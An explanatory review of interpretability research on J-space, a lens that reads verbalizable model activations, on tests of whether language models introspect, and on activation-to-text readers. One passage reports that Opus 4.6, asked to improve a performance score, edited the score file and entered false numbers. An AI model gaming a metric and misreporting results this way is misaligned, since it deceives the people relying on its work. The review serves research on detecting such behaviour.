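To read a new activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, which are a rescaling and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

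$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

This gives a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary.

Averaging across prompts can change which word the lens lists. Suppose a small change to an activation raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of three prompts. The same change raises the score of "eight" by 3 in one of them, a prompt about legs, but lowers it by 1 and 2 in the other two. The average is 1 for "spider" and 0 for "eight", so the lens lists "spider". Using only the prompt about legs would have put "eight" first.

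The older logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the unembedding matrix directly, which works well in late layers but often gives gibberish in earlier ones. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

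### The size and location of J-space

At each layer, every word or word piece in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than the stream has dimensions, so adding up enough of them could produce almost any activation. J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding only a few of them, usually at most 25, each multiplied by a positive number, so it isn't a separate compartment or a group of neurons. Researchers can split any activation into the nearest point in J-space and a remainder, much as an SAE splits it into features and an error, except that the vocabulary's J-lens vectors take the place of the SAE's features.

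In Sonnet 4.5, J-space has meaningful contents from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In earlier layers the J-lens mostly produces noise, and in later layers it mostly shows the next token. Within this range, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active, accounting for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

The number of separate ideas is smaller than 25 because some entries are related. After the single word "shark", for example, the list already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a series of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any time across all these layers, and only one or two in a single layer.

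One experiment supports the lower boundary without using the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a blend of two countries' embeddings. In early layers the activations reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model they settled sharply on one country or the other.

### Report and control

According to global workspace theory, which is influential in neuroscience, many specialised brain processes share a small amount of information through a common "workspace". This makes the information available for speech and deliberate thought. Gurnee and colleagues tested J-space for five properties associated with such a workspace: report, control, reasoning, flexible use and selectivity.

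To test whether the model could report its internal states, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model output that word, and when they replaced the "Soccer" vector with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This isn't surprising, because they had built the lens to find directions that affect the output.

A stronger test instead used vectors taken from the model's activations when someone asked it to talk about a concept. Only 6% to 7% of the variation in these vectors was in J-space. The researchers scaled the J-space part and the remainder to the same size and swapped each in turn. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The 5% disappeared when they stopped the remainder from affecting J-space in later layers. A model can therefore represent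 a lot about a concept in a form that doesn't help it name the concept.

To test control, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. "Orange" topped the list. When they told it to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. But mentioning the target in the prompt worked almost as well as telling the model to focus on it. The better evidence for control is that targets appeared less often when the model was told to ignore them than when the prompt only mentioned them.

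The model's control over its internal states also seems limited to J-space. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" became more prominent in the lens output, but the reading from a Python-code probe outside J-space barely changed.

### Reasoning and flexible use

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal, which the prompt doesn't name. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

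Swapping the two animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the two answers. The two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth if the animal swap worked only because the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8". In that case, the swap would not be evidence of reasoning. On a larger set of 90 questions, the researchers again built vectors for the unstated step without the lens. The J-space part of these vectors changed the answer 61% of the time. The remainder changed it 28% of the time, but only 6% when it could not act through J-space.

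To test flexible use, researchers swapped "France" for "China" in J-space while the model answered questions about France's capital, language and continent. It answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps worked at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Countries were the most successful category, with 42 of 48 swaps working at normal strength, while none of the 48 number swaps did. Either the model handles small numbers outside J-space, or its representations of them don't match the vectors for number words.

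The weights also act differently on J-space than on other directions. MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and certain attention heads copy them from one position to another. When researchers planted a concept in the model's activations, the model reported it 54% of the time. Switching off copying heads that made up 1% of the heads in these layers cut that rate to 9%, while switching off random heads didn't reduce it. An explanation given after an answer probably relies on such heads, because it has to draw on earlier positions.

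### Tasks that don't depend on J-space

The fifth property, selectivity, means that only some tasks depend on J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage, without naming the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
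| Say whether the language changes partway through, when a French sentence has been added | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so a word's presence there doesn't prove that the model is using it for the task.

In another experiment, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters each line contains. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed that answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

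### What the model can do without J-space

The researchers also removed most of J-space's contents at once. At each position, over a band of layers, they deleted the ten strongest J-lens vectors, except any for words the model was about to output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the model was still fluent and recalled simple facts but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact.

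The evidence on simple recall is more mixed than the summary suggests. Scores hardly changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, or on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage the model can read. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the fact, the score fell well below Haiku's. The model can apparently recognise a correct fact without J-space, but it's less clear how well it can produce one. Trivia questions often describe their subject indirectly, so some of the drop may come from failing to work out what the question is about.

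The model's performance on maths problems declined much less when it wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written text stores intermediate results that J-space would otherwise have to hold.

A milder version of the deletion made the model's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical. The same happened to its descriptions of other people's experiences, so J-space seems to support this kind of language in general. The change therefore doesn't show that the original descriptions came from the model observing itself.

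### Knowing a fact but not how it was retrieved

Gurnee and colleagues found that reports depend on J-space and that some other tasks don't. If simple recall can run outside J-space, it's reasonable to infer that a model could know that Paris is the capital of France but be unable to report how it retrieved that fact. They didn't test this inference by asking a model to explain how it had recalled a fact.

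Replacing France with China seems to count against this, since it changed the answer to a simple question about a capital. The swap shows that recall can take its subject from J-space, but not that it must. Even if it must, J-space would contain "France" and then "Paris", but not the computation in between.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of three responses that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda argues that the J-lens shows the variables in a computation but reveals little about how the model computes them. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in Opus 4.5, in that order. A model might therefore correctly report that it reached 21 first, but still have to guess how it added 4 and 17. This would fit Haiku's false claim that it carried the 1. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene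 and Lionel Naccache also connect Haiku's mistake to the limits of J-space, though they say the evidence is not yet sufficient.

A model could perhaps bring the missing information into J-space when asked, as it did with the length of a line. But in that case it had already computed a count. A layer that combines the outputs of thousands of neurons doesn't need to produce a word or number describing how it combined them.

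Models also fail to mention some states that they could report. In one test, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false numbers. A model may not mention something because it can't put it into words or because nothing led it to do so.

### What the commentators accept and dispute

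Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory, so they know it well but also have a stake in it. Their account of consciousness involves both making information available throughout the system and self-monitoring. They think J-space meets the first condition, but they see only preliminary signs of the second. One sign is that "damn" appears in the lens after the model fails to suppress a thought. Self-monitoring matters more for explanations, but this example suggests only that the model registers a failure, not that it can identify the cause.

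They also list differences from the brain. Brain activity loops back through the same circuits, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once. They wanted stronger evidence that information enters J-space all at once or not at all, and the experiment with blended countries provides some of it.

Another test separates naming a word from avoiding it. Researchers gave a model a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then removed "France" from the earlier J-space layers. The model could still name France when asked which country the text described. But when asked for a different country, it became about five times as likely to say France. So the early J-space representation seems to help the model avoid a word more than it helps the model say it.

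Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, find strong evidence that models have some representations available for report and reasoning, but aren't convinced that these form one connected system. For example, representations used in arithmetic and in creative writing might become reportable through separate mechanisms. They also point out that the J-lens selects for vectors with large effects, so it's less surprising that many parts of the network respond to them.

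The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more critical. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises his argument that J-space is trivial and unfalsifiable as a theory of consciousness, because Anthropic dropped most requirements for a workspace except those that naturally accompany reportability. Hoel also objects that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure and that Anthropic chose the layer boundaries after seeing the data. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both points. The criticism of the word "workspace" seems fair, but it does little to weaken the experiments on reasoning. The rest of each vector could have influenced the two-step answers as much as the J-space part did, but it had less influence.

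### Replications on open models

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Nanda reports that the core claims held up, though the detailed results were mixed. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well. The tests on other languages and typing errors succeeded, but those on arithmetic and planning rhymes failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the setup had mistakes.

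The two-step questions matter most. Swapping the unstated step changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. A direct connection, such as the one between France and Paris, could therefore explain the result without any intermediate reasoning. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Until someone tries harder ones, the evidence that J-space carries reasoning comes mainly from Claude.

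Smaller replications mostly show that the method is easy to reproduce. *JLence*, an independent project, rebuilt it on a single Mac for four Qwen and Gemma models with between 1.5 billion and 9 billion weights. Its numerical checks confirm that the code calculates the Jacobian correctly, but they don't show whether these models have a workspace.

### What a lens for single words can miss

The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also built vectors for longer words by averaging the activations just before each word appeared. Replacing the "Tchaikovsky" vector with the "Beethoven" vector changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But these vectors sometimes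 reveal the final answer too early and miss the intermediate steps.

Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, so the lens can show more of the model's states. Nanda's group found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared after ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse with no context. Suppressing these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns, though this result is preliminary. An English-based model might have the same state, but the lens couldn't show it if no single token expressed it.

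A list of words also omits the relations between them, so "dog", "man" and "bite" could describe either one biting the other. Natural language autoencoders describe activations in full sentences, which can express such relations but may contain invented details.

For these reasons, a concept's absence from the lens doesn't show that the model can't report it. The lens also finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack reportable content or the lens fails to detect it.

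## Tests of whether models can observe their own processing

A model can describe itself correctly without observing its own processing. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer probably learned this from its training data, as Jack Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A self-report counts as introspection only if the state it describes caused the report.

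### What a test has to show

A test of introspection has to show that a model's report of its internal state is accurate, that changing the state changes the report, and that the model didn't work out the answer from evidence anyone could see. Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own mental states because they can learn about them in a way others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can usually feel but a friend has to guess from what you say and do. To test a model for privileged access, researchers usually give a second model the same behavioural evidence and see whether it performs as well.

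Sampling temperature shows why this comparison matters. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software divides every token's score $s_i$ by the temperature $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

If Paris scores 2 points more than Lyon, Paris is about seven times as likely at a temperature of 1, but less than three times as likely at a temperature of 2. The software applies the temperature $T$ after the network has computed the scores, so the network never receives it.

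*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes conversations in which Google's Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The paper counts this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested the idea more systematically. Whatever the real setting, models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after writing a "factual" one. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and a different model that read the same text did just as well. The models were apparently judging the style of the sentence.

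### Models that predict their own answers

A model has something to observe when asked about its own next answer. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer such questions. For example, a model might continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, it is asked for the second character of the answer it would produce and has to reply "u" without writing out any reasoning.

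Without training on examples of their own behaviour, the models predicted it about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. After training on 30,000 such examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time on new sets of questions. GPT-4o, a stronger model at the time, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time after training on the same examples, and giving it more examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted it, with 49.4% accuracy compared with 36.6%.

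Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about what GPT-4o would do. GPT-4o's predictions about itself still matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% versus 21.7%), which suggests that they depended on its current state.

The researchers suspect that the models simulate themselves. For example, the middle layers might compute the answer "Fuji", and later layers might then extract its second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict the length of a reply or the name of a story's main character, since a model can't produce a whole story internally before its first token. A model that simulates itself has access to its answer, but not necessarily to how it reached it. Anyone who can run the model could get the same information by giving it the original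 prompt.

The advantage disappeared for a more useful kind of prediction. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to pressure such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found something similar when models predicted how often they would behave in various ways. Models given a record of their own past behaviour made predictions that had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same record, so the useful information was in the record.

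### Grammar and nearly identical models

Comparing Llama with GPT-4o is a weak test because the models differ in many ways, and each might predict itself better simply because its general habits suit its own behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared much more similar models, including pairs of OLMo models that differ only in the random numbers used to start training.

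They measured a model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. For a pair of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", they first compared the probabilities the model gives to each:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

In one test, researchers asked a model which of two sentences was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one answer. If the model answers by consulting its own knowledge, its stated preferences should match the probabilities it assigns to the sentences more closely than they match those assigned by a very similar model.

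Song and colleagues found no such advantage in any of their tests on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The models usually chose the grammatical sentence under both methods, but the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25. The result was the same when the models chose the likelier next word, even in nonsense text where no answer was right.

Comparing a model with a near twin is fairer, but it makes a real advantage harder to detect. Suppose a model's stated preferences correlate at 0.25 with its own probabilities, and those probabilities correlate at 0.9 with its twin's. Its stated preferences could then correlate at about 0.225 with the twin's probabilities even if they depended only on its own, and a difference of 0.025 is easy to miss. The result is therefore stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones, and it comes from models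 that had not been trained to predict themselves. It does show that asking a model about grammar is a poor way to find out what it has learned.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey took a more direct approach, which was to create an internal state and ask the model about it. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", the researchers record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread." They then subtract the average activations for many other words:

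$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{other words}}).$$

In a new conversation, researchers tell the model that they may inject "thoughts" into its activations and ask whether it detects one. They add a vector representing a concept to the residual stream while the model reads the end of the prompt and answers, a technique called concept injection.

With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's publicly released Claude models never reported one, so the true rate of false alarms is probably below about 3%. In successful trials, the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. Someone who saw only the conversation couldn't have known about the injection either.

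Injecting the vector for "bread" might simply make the model more likely to say "bread". Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed anything, because a tendency to say "bread" wouldn't explain a "yes". The vectors might also have made "yes" more likely in general, but injecting them didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions. However, according to *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), later studies of other models found that "yes" answers can come from such a general increase.

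Opus 4.1 is better at detecting that something has changed than at describing it. When Lindsey injected the negative of a concept's vector at a higher strength, the model detected the change about as often, but the words it named followed no pattern. Even when it named the right concept, it added details it may have invented, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

Another experiment tested whether a model consults its earlier states without being asked to introspect. The researchers made Opus 4.1 answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally called the word an accident. When they injected the "bread" vector before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a false reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word didn't have this effect, so the model was checking the word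 against earlier activations.

Much of the ability seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In Lindsey's tests, models without this training claimed to detect injections at least as often without an injection as with one. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues also found that detection was strongest when a model answered as its trained assistant character.

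### Introspection or a sense that something is odd

A model could pass Lindsey's test by noticing that something is unusual, without recognising that someone has altered its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this with a condition they call "gaslighting", in which they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept but don't alter its activations. They used open models because they couldn't run the test on the Claude models Lindsey had used.

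When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, they often detected injections and rarely raised false alarms in normal trials. But they also labelled many gaslighting trials, in which the text had been manipulated, as injections. Adding text manipulation as a third choice didn't help. Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that its activations had been altered, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. So these models' reports don't show that they can tell an internal change from an odd prompt.

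Singh and colleagues also want evidence of what they call second-order computation, in which one part of the network represents something about another part's state. A model uses its activations in every task, but it isn't introspecting when it judges whether a review is positive. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would depend on the internal state and could be very accurate, yet few people would call them self-knowledge.

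Singh and colleagues also examined tests that don't involve injection. In one, researchers sorted sentences into groups according to a model's activations and asked the model to predict the group for new sentences. Simple classifiers using only the input embeddings could match or beat the models. A related test concerned whether a model favours its stored knowledge or a contradiction in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B predicted one set of labels with 48% accuracy, while a classifier using only the embeddings of two names reached 57%. Success on these tests therefore isn't evidence that a model has privileged access to its own processing.

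Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a harder injection test in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. The prompt lists ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The text is the same each time, so the model has to use its activations to find the right position. The score depends only on the model's first output token, so the model can't get clues from its own earlier output.

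| Model | Right position after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would give 10% accuracy. These averages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary concepts, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Llama also gave many false alarms with some sets of labels. But the models scored below chance with random vectors of the same size, so they weren't just reacting to large activations, as the rule imagined by Singh and colleagues would.

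Zou and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. 32 "gate" heads influence whether the model reports an injection, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. When they made the router heads attend to a different position, that position became the model's most common answer. This is good evidence that the report depends on the injected state.

The experiment addresses the concern that models rely on clues in the text, but a detector for unusual activations could still do the task. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a kind of introspection if the report depends on the change but isn't a direct translation of it. This disagreement is more about the meaning of "introspection" than about what the models can do.

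### Changes that models don't report

Other alterations leave clear traces in a model's activations but not in its reports. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models while they worked on standard benchmark questions, then asked the models whether anything had changed. Controls included "sham" runs with no alteration, random disturbances, and an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the visible text.

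The main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a sham run, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5, and the result across 11,216 pairs of runs was 0.5007. The sample was large enough to make this difference statistically distinguishable from chance, but the difference is too small to be useful for monitoring, and another way of scoring unreadable answers would reverse it.

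The models' activations already contained the information needed to detect the alterations. A linear probe on them distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B and 75% in Mistral 7B. In later layers, just before the models produced their answers, probes made no errors on the test examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report alterations. It correctly identified all 100 altered and 100 sham runs in a test with alterations it had not seen in training.

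Ordinary Qwen almost always answered that nothing had changed, but it was less confident after an alteration. Its confidence separated altered runs from sham runs with a score of 0.647. This may not be introspection either, because an alteration could make the model less certain without the model detecting it.

Ferrara tested Llama 3.1 8B, as did Zou and colleagues, but altered different things, which probably explains why their results seem to conflict. Zou and colleagues injected vectors for familiar concepts, with a layer and strength chosen to suit each model, while Ferrara's alterations did not correspond to any known concept. In Lindsey's experiments, too, random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors for Opus 4.1 to detect them, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. Models may be able to report a change only when it resembles something they could ordinarily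 put into words.

A model can fail to report an internal state even when it is able to learn to name it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still detect it where the model formed its answer. With training, the model could name the state without error. Without that training, it reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

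### When answers and self-reports share a cause

Training can make a model's reports of its internal states accurate, but the model might learn to produce them from another signal that correlates with those states. Two studies from 2026 therefore looked for internal states that influence both a model's behaviour and its account of that behaviour.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One was Gregor Samsa, who had to choose between washing machines. Each character has a hidden list of weights $p_i$ for five attributes, such as noise and price. With each attribute $x_i$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the character chooses the object with the higher value of

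$$U(x) = \sum_i p_i x_i.$$

Suppose Samsa gives noise a weight of −3 and price a weight of −1, and doesn't care about anything else. A machine with noise 0.2 and price 0.8 scores −1.4, while one with noise 0.6 and price 0.1 scores −1.9, so Samsa picks the quieter one. The training examples include only choices like this, not the weights. Because the weights are random, a model can't guess them from common sense.

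The researchers compared the weights implied by the model's choices with the intended weights and with the weights it reported in a separate conversation. At step 1,000 of training, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report its preferences.

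Between these two points, the information about preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this let the model's existing machinery for producing descriptions use it. To test the idea, they trained only the early layers of the smaller Qwen3 14B, which forced the information to stay there. The model then reported its preferences much more accurately than when they trained every layer.

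They also estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights mattered to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of estimates had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports, compared with 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate reports. Comparing these estimates might be a way to check a self-report without knowing whether its content is true. However, all the accurate models started from the later point in training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier point, so other differences between those starting points might explain some of the gap.

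The experiment is better evidence about causes than about privileged access. An observer who saw enough of the model's choices could work out the weights, as the researchers did with a standard statistical method. The model may also have stored a description of each character's preferences instead of observing how it makes a choice.

Guo and colleagues found a similar connection in Qwen3-8B, where copying activations between questions changed answers and explanations together. When other training changed the model's behaviour, its explanations changed to match, without new examples of correct explanations. Qwen could also learn to describe itself from the explanations of a different model that behaved similarly. The method worked only if the examples stayed fairly close to what Qwen was doing during training.

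*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a related kind of training on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B but found no privileged access. Each model became better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect its behaviour, but the other model predicted those effects equally well after training on the same facts. This result is compatible with Guo and colleagues' findings, because a report can depend on the model's internal states even if an outsider could predict the same thing from its behaviour. Guo and colleagues' evidence also comes from the questions on which the model's behaviour had drifted, and an average over all questions could hide an advantage on those.

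### Why there is no single answer

The tests disagree partly because they ask models about different things.

| Self-report | Is it accurate? | Does the state cause it? | Does the model beat an outside observer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling temperature | No better than chance | No sign of it | No |
| Which sentence is more grammatical | Usually, but it matches the model's own probabilities poorly | Unclear | No |
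| A property of its own short answer, after training | About half the time | Probably | Yes |
| Whether it will give in to pressure, after training | About three-quarters of the time | Unclear | No |
| An injected concept (Opus 4.1) | About 20% of the time, with few false alarms | Yes | Yes |
| The position of an injected concept | 44% to 66% of the time | Yes | Yes, since the text is always the same |
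| Other changes to activations, without training | No better than chance | No | No |
| Preferences learned from examples | Fairly accurate in the largest Qwen model tested | Probably | Not tested |

Success on one test in the table is weak evidence of success on the others. Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best when Lindsey injected them about two-thirds of the way through its layers, but injections just over halfway through most affected its judgement of whether it had meant to say a word. These abilities probably use different mechanisms, and training can add one without adding the rest.

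Whether models can introspect also depends on the definition of introspection. Some models can introspect about a few things, unreliably, if the term means giving an accurate report that depends on an internal state and that an outsider couldn't match. Singh and colleagues propose a stricter definition, which also requires the model to represent its own states as its own. None of these experiments has shown that.

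The models' self-reports that were more accurate than an outside observer's concern what the answer will be, or whether and where a concept has appeared in the activations. None of them explains how a model reached an answer.

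## Translating activations into text

If a model (the target) can't explain its own answers reliably, researchers can train another model (the reader) to describe the target's activations. The reader, often a fine-tuned copy of the target, takes an activation vector in place of a word and describes it in English. Because the target computed that vector while answering, the reader doesn't rely on the target's own explanation. But the reader is also a language model, so its descriptions can be just as plausible and unfaithful as the target's explanations.

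### Answering questions about an activation

The earliest method of this kind, Patchscopes (2024), needs no training. Researchers copy an activation vector from one prompt into another, such as "The name of the city is", and let the model continue. LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced later that year, trains a reader model. Researchers give the model being studied hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and train the reader model to answer questions about its tone or persona from its activations, using the instructions to determine the correct answers.

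Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two more sources of correct answers. Existing datasets supplied yes-or-no labels, such as whether a film review is positive. Ordinary text supplied the rest, because the reader also had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. The resulting model, called an activation oracle, has a placeholder token in its prompt for each activation $v$. After the second layer, the program adds $v$ to the placeholder's own vector $h$:

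$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The formula gives every added vector the same length as $h$, whichever layer it came from.

The researchers tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other interpretability method. The test is fairly demanding because the word isn't in the text and the oracle wasn't trained on activations from fine-tuned models. But oracles guess when they have little information, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty.

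In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) describe a simple way to filter out guesses. They asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of the items.

A reader can also answer correctly without learning anything about the target's processing. An activation often contains enough information to reconstruct the prompt, which the reader can then answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using questions about facts such as a country's currency. A LatentQA reader based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, the same as the original model given only the text. Patchscopes averaged 38%. In tests where the reader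 had knowledge the target lacked, it often attributed that knowledge to the target.

### Learning from experiments on the target

A reader could learn more about the target's processing if the correct answers it learns from came from experiments on the target. Li, Guo and colleagues tried three kinds of answers in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). For SAE features, they used existing descriptions of what activates each one. They also copied activations from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed to Italy. For multiple-choice questions that contained hints, they removed the hints and recorded the new answers.

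The table shows how often models trained on the last two kinds of experiment predicted the result exactly, when the target was Qwen3-8B.

| Model making the prediction | Effect of replacing activations | Effect of removing a hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations, which other researchers dispute. The paper's results for SAE features suggest a simpler explanation, that a model may only need activations similar to the target's to describe the target's features. A copy of the target meets this condition, but a closely related model may too. Llama 3 8B described the features of Llama 3.1 8B as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, with scores of 77.0 and 76.2 out of 100, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

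### How a natural language autoencoder works

All of these methods require researchers to know the correct answers for the training examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this requirement by checking whether a second model can rebuild the activation from its description. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, but describes an activation with a few hundred tokens of English instead of a short list of features.

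An NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the target:

- **The verbalizer** receives an activation $h$ from one layer of the target, in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a description $z$ in four or five short passages.
- **The reconstructor** has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$, and a simple learned formula turns its activation at the last token into a guess, $R(z)$, at the original vector.

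Training reduces the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{mean}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives 1.

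The verbalizer initially writes nonsense, because it has never received a vector from a late layer as an embedding. Training therefore begins with a "warm start", in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. This typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

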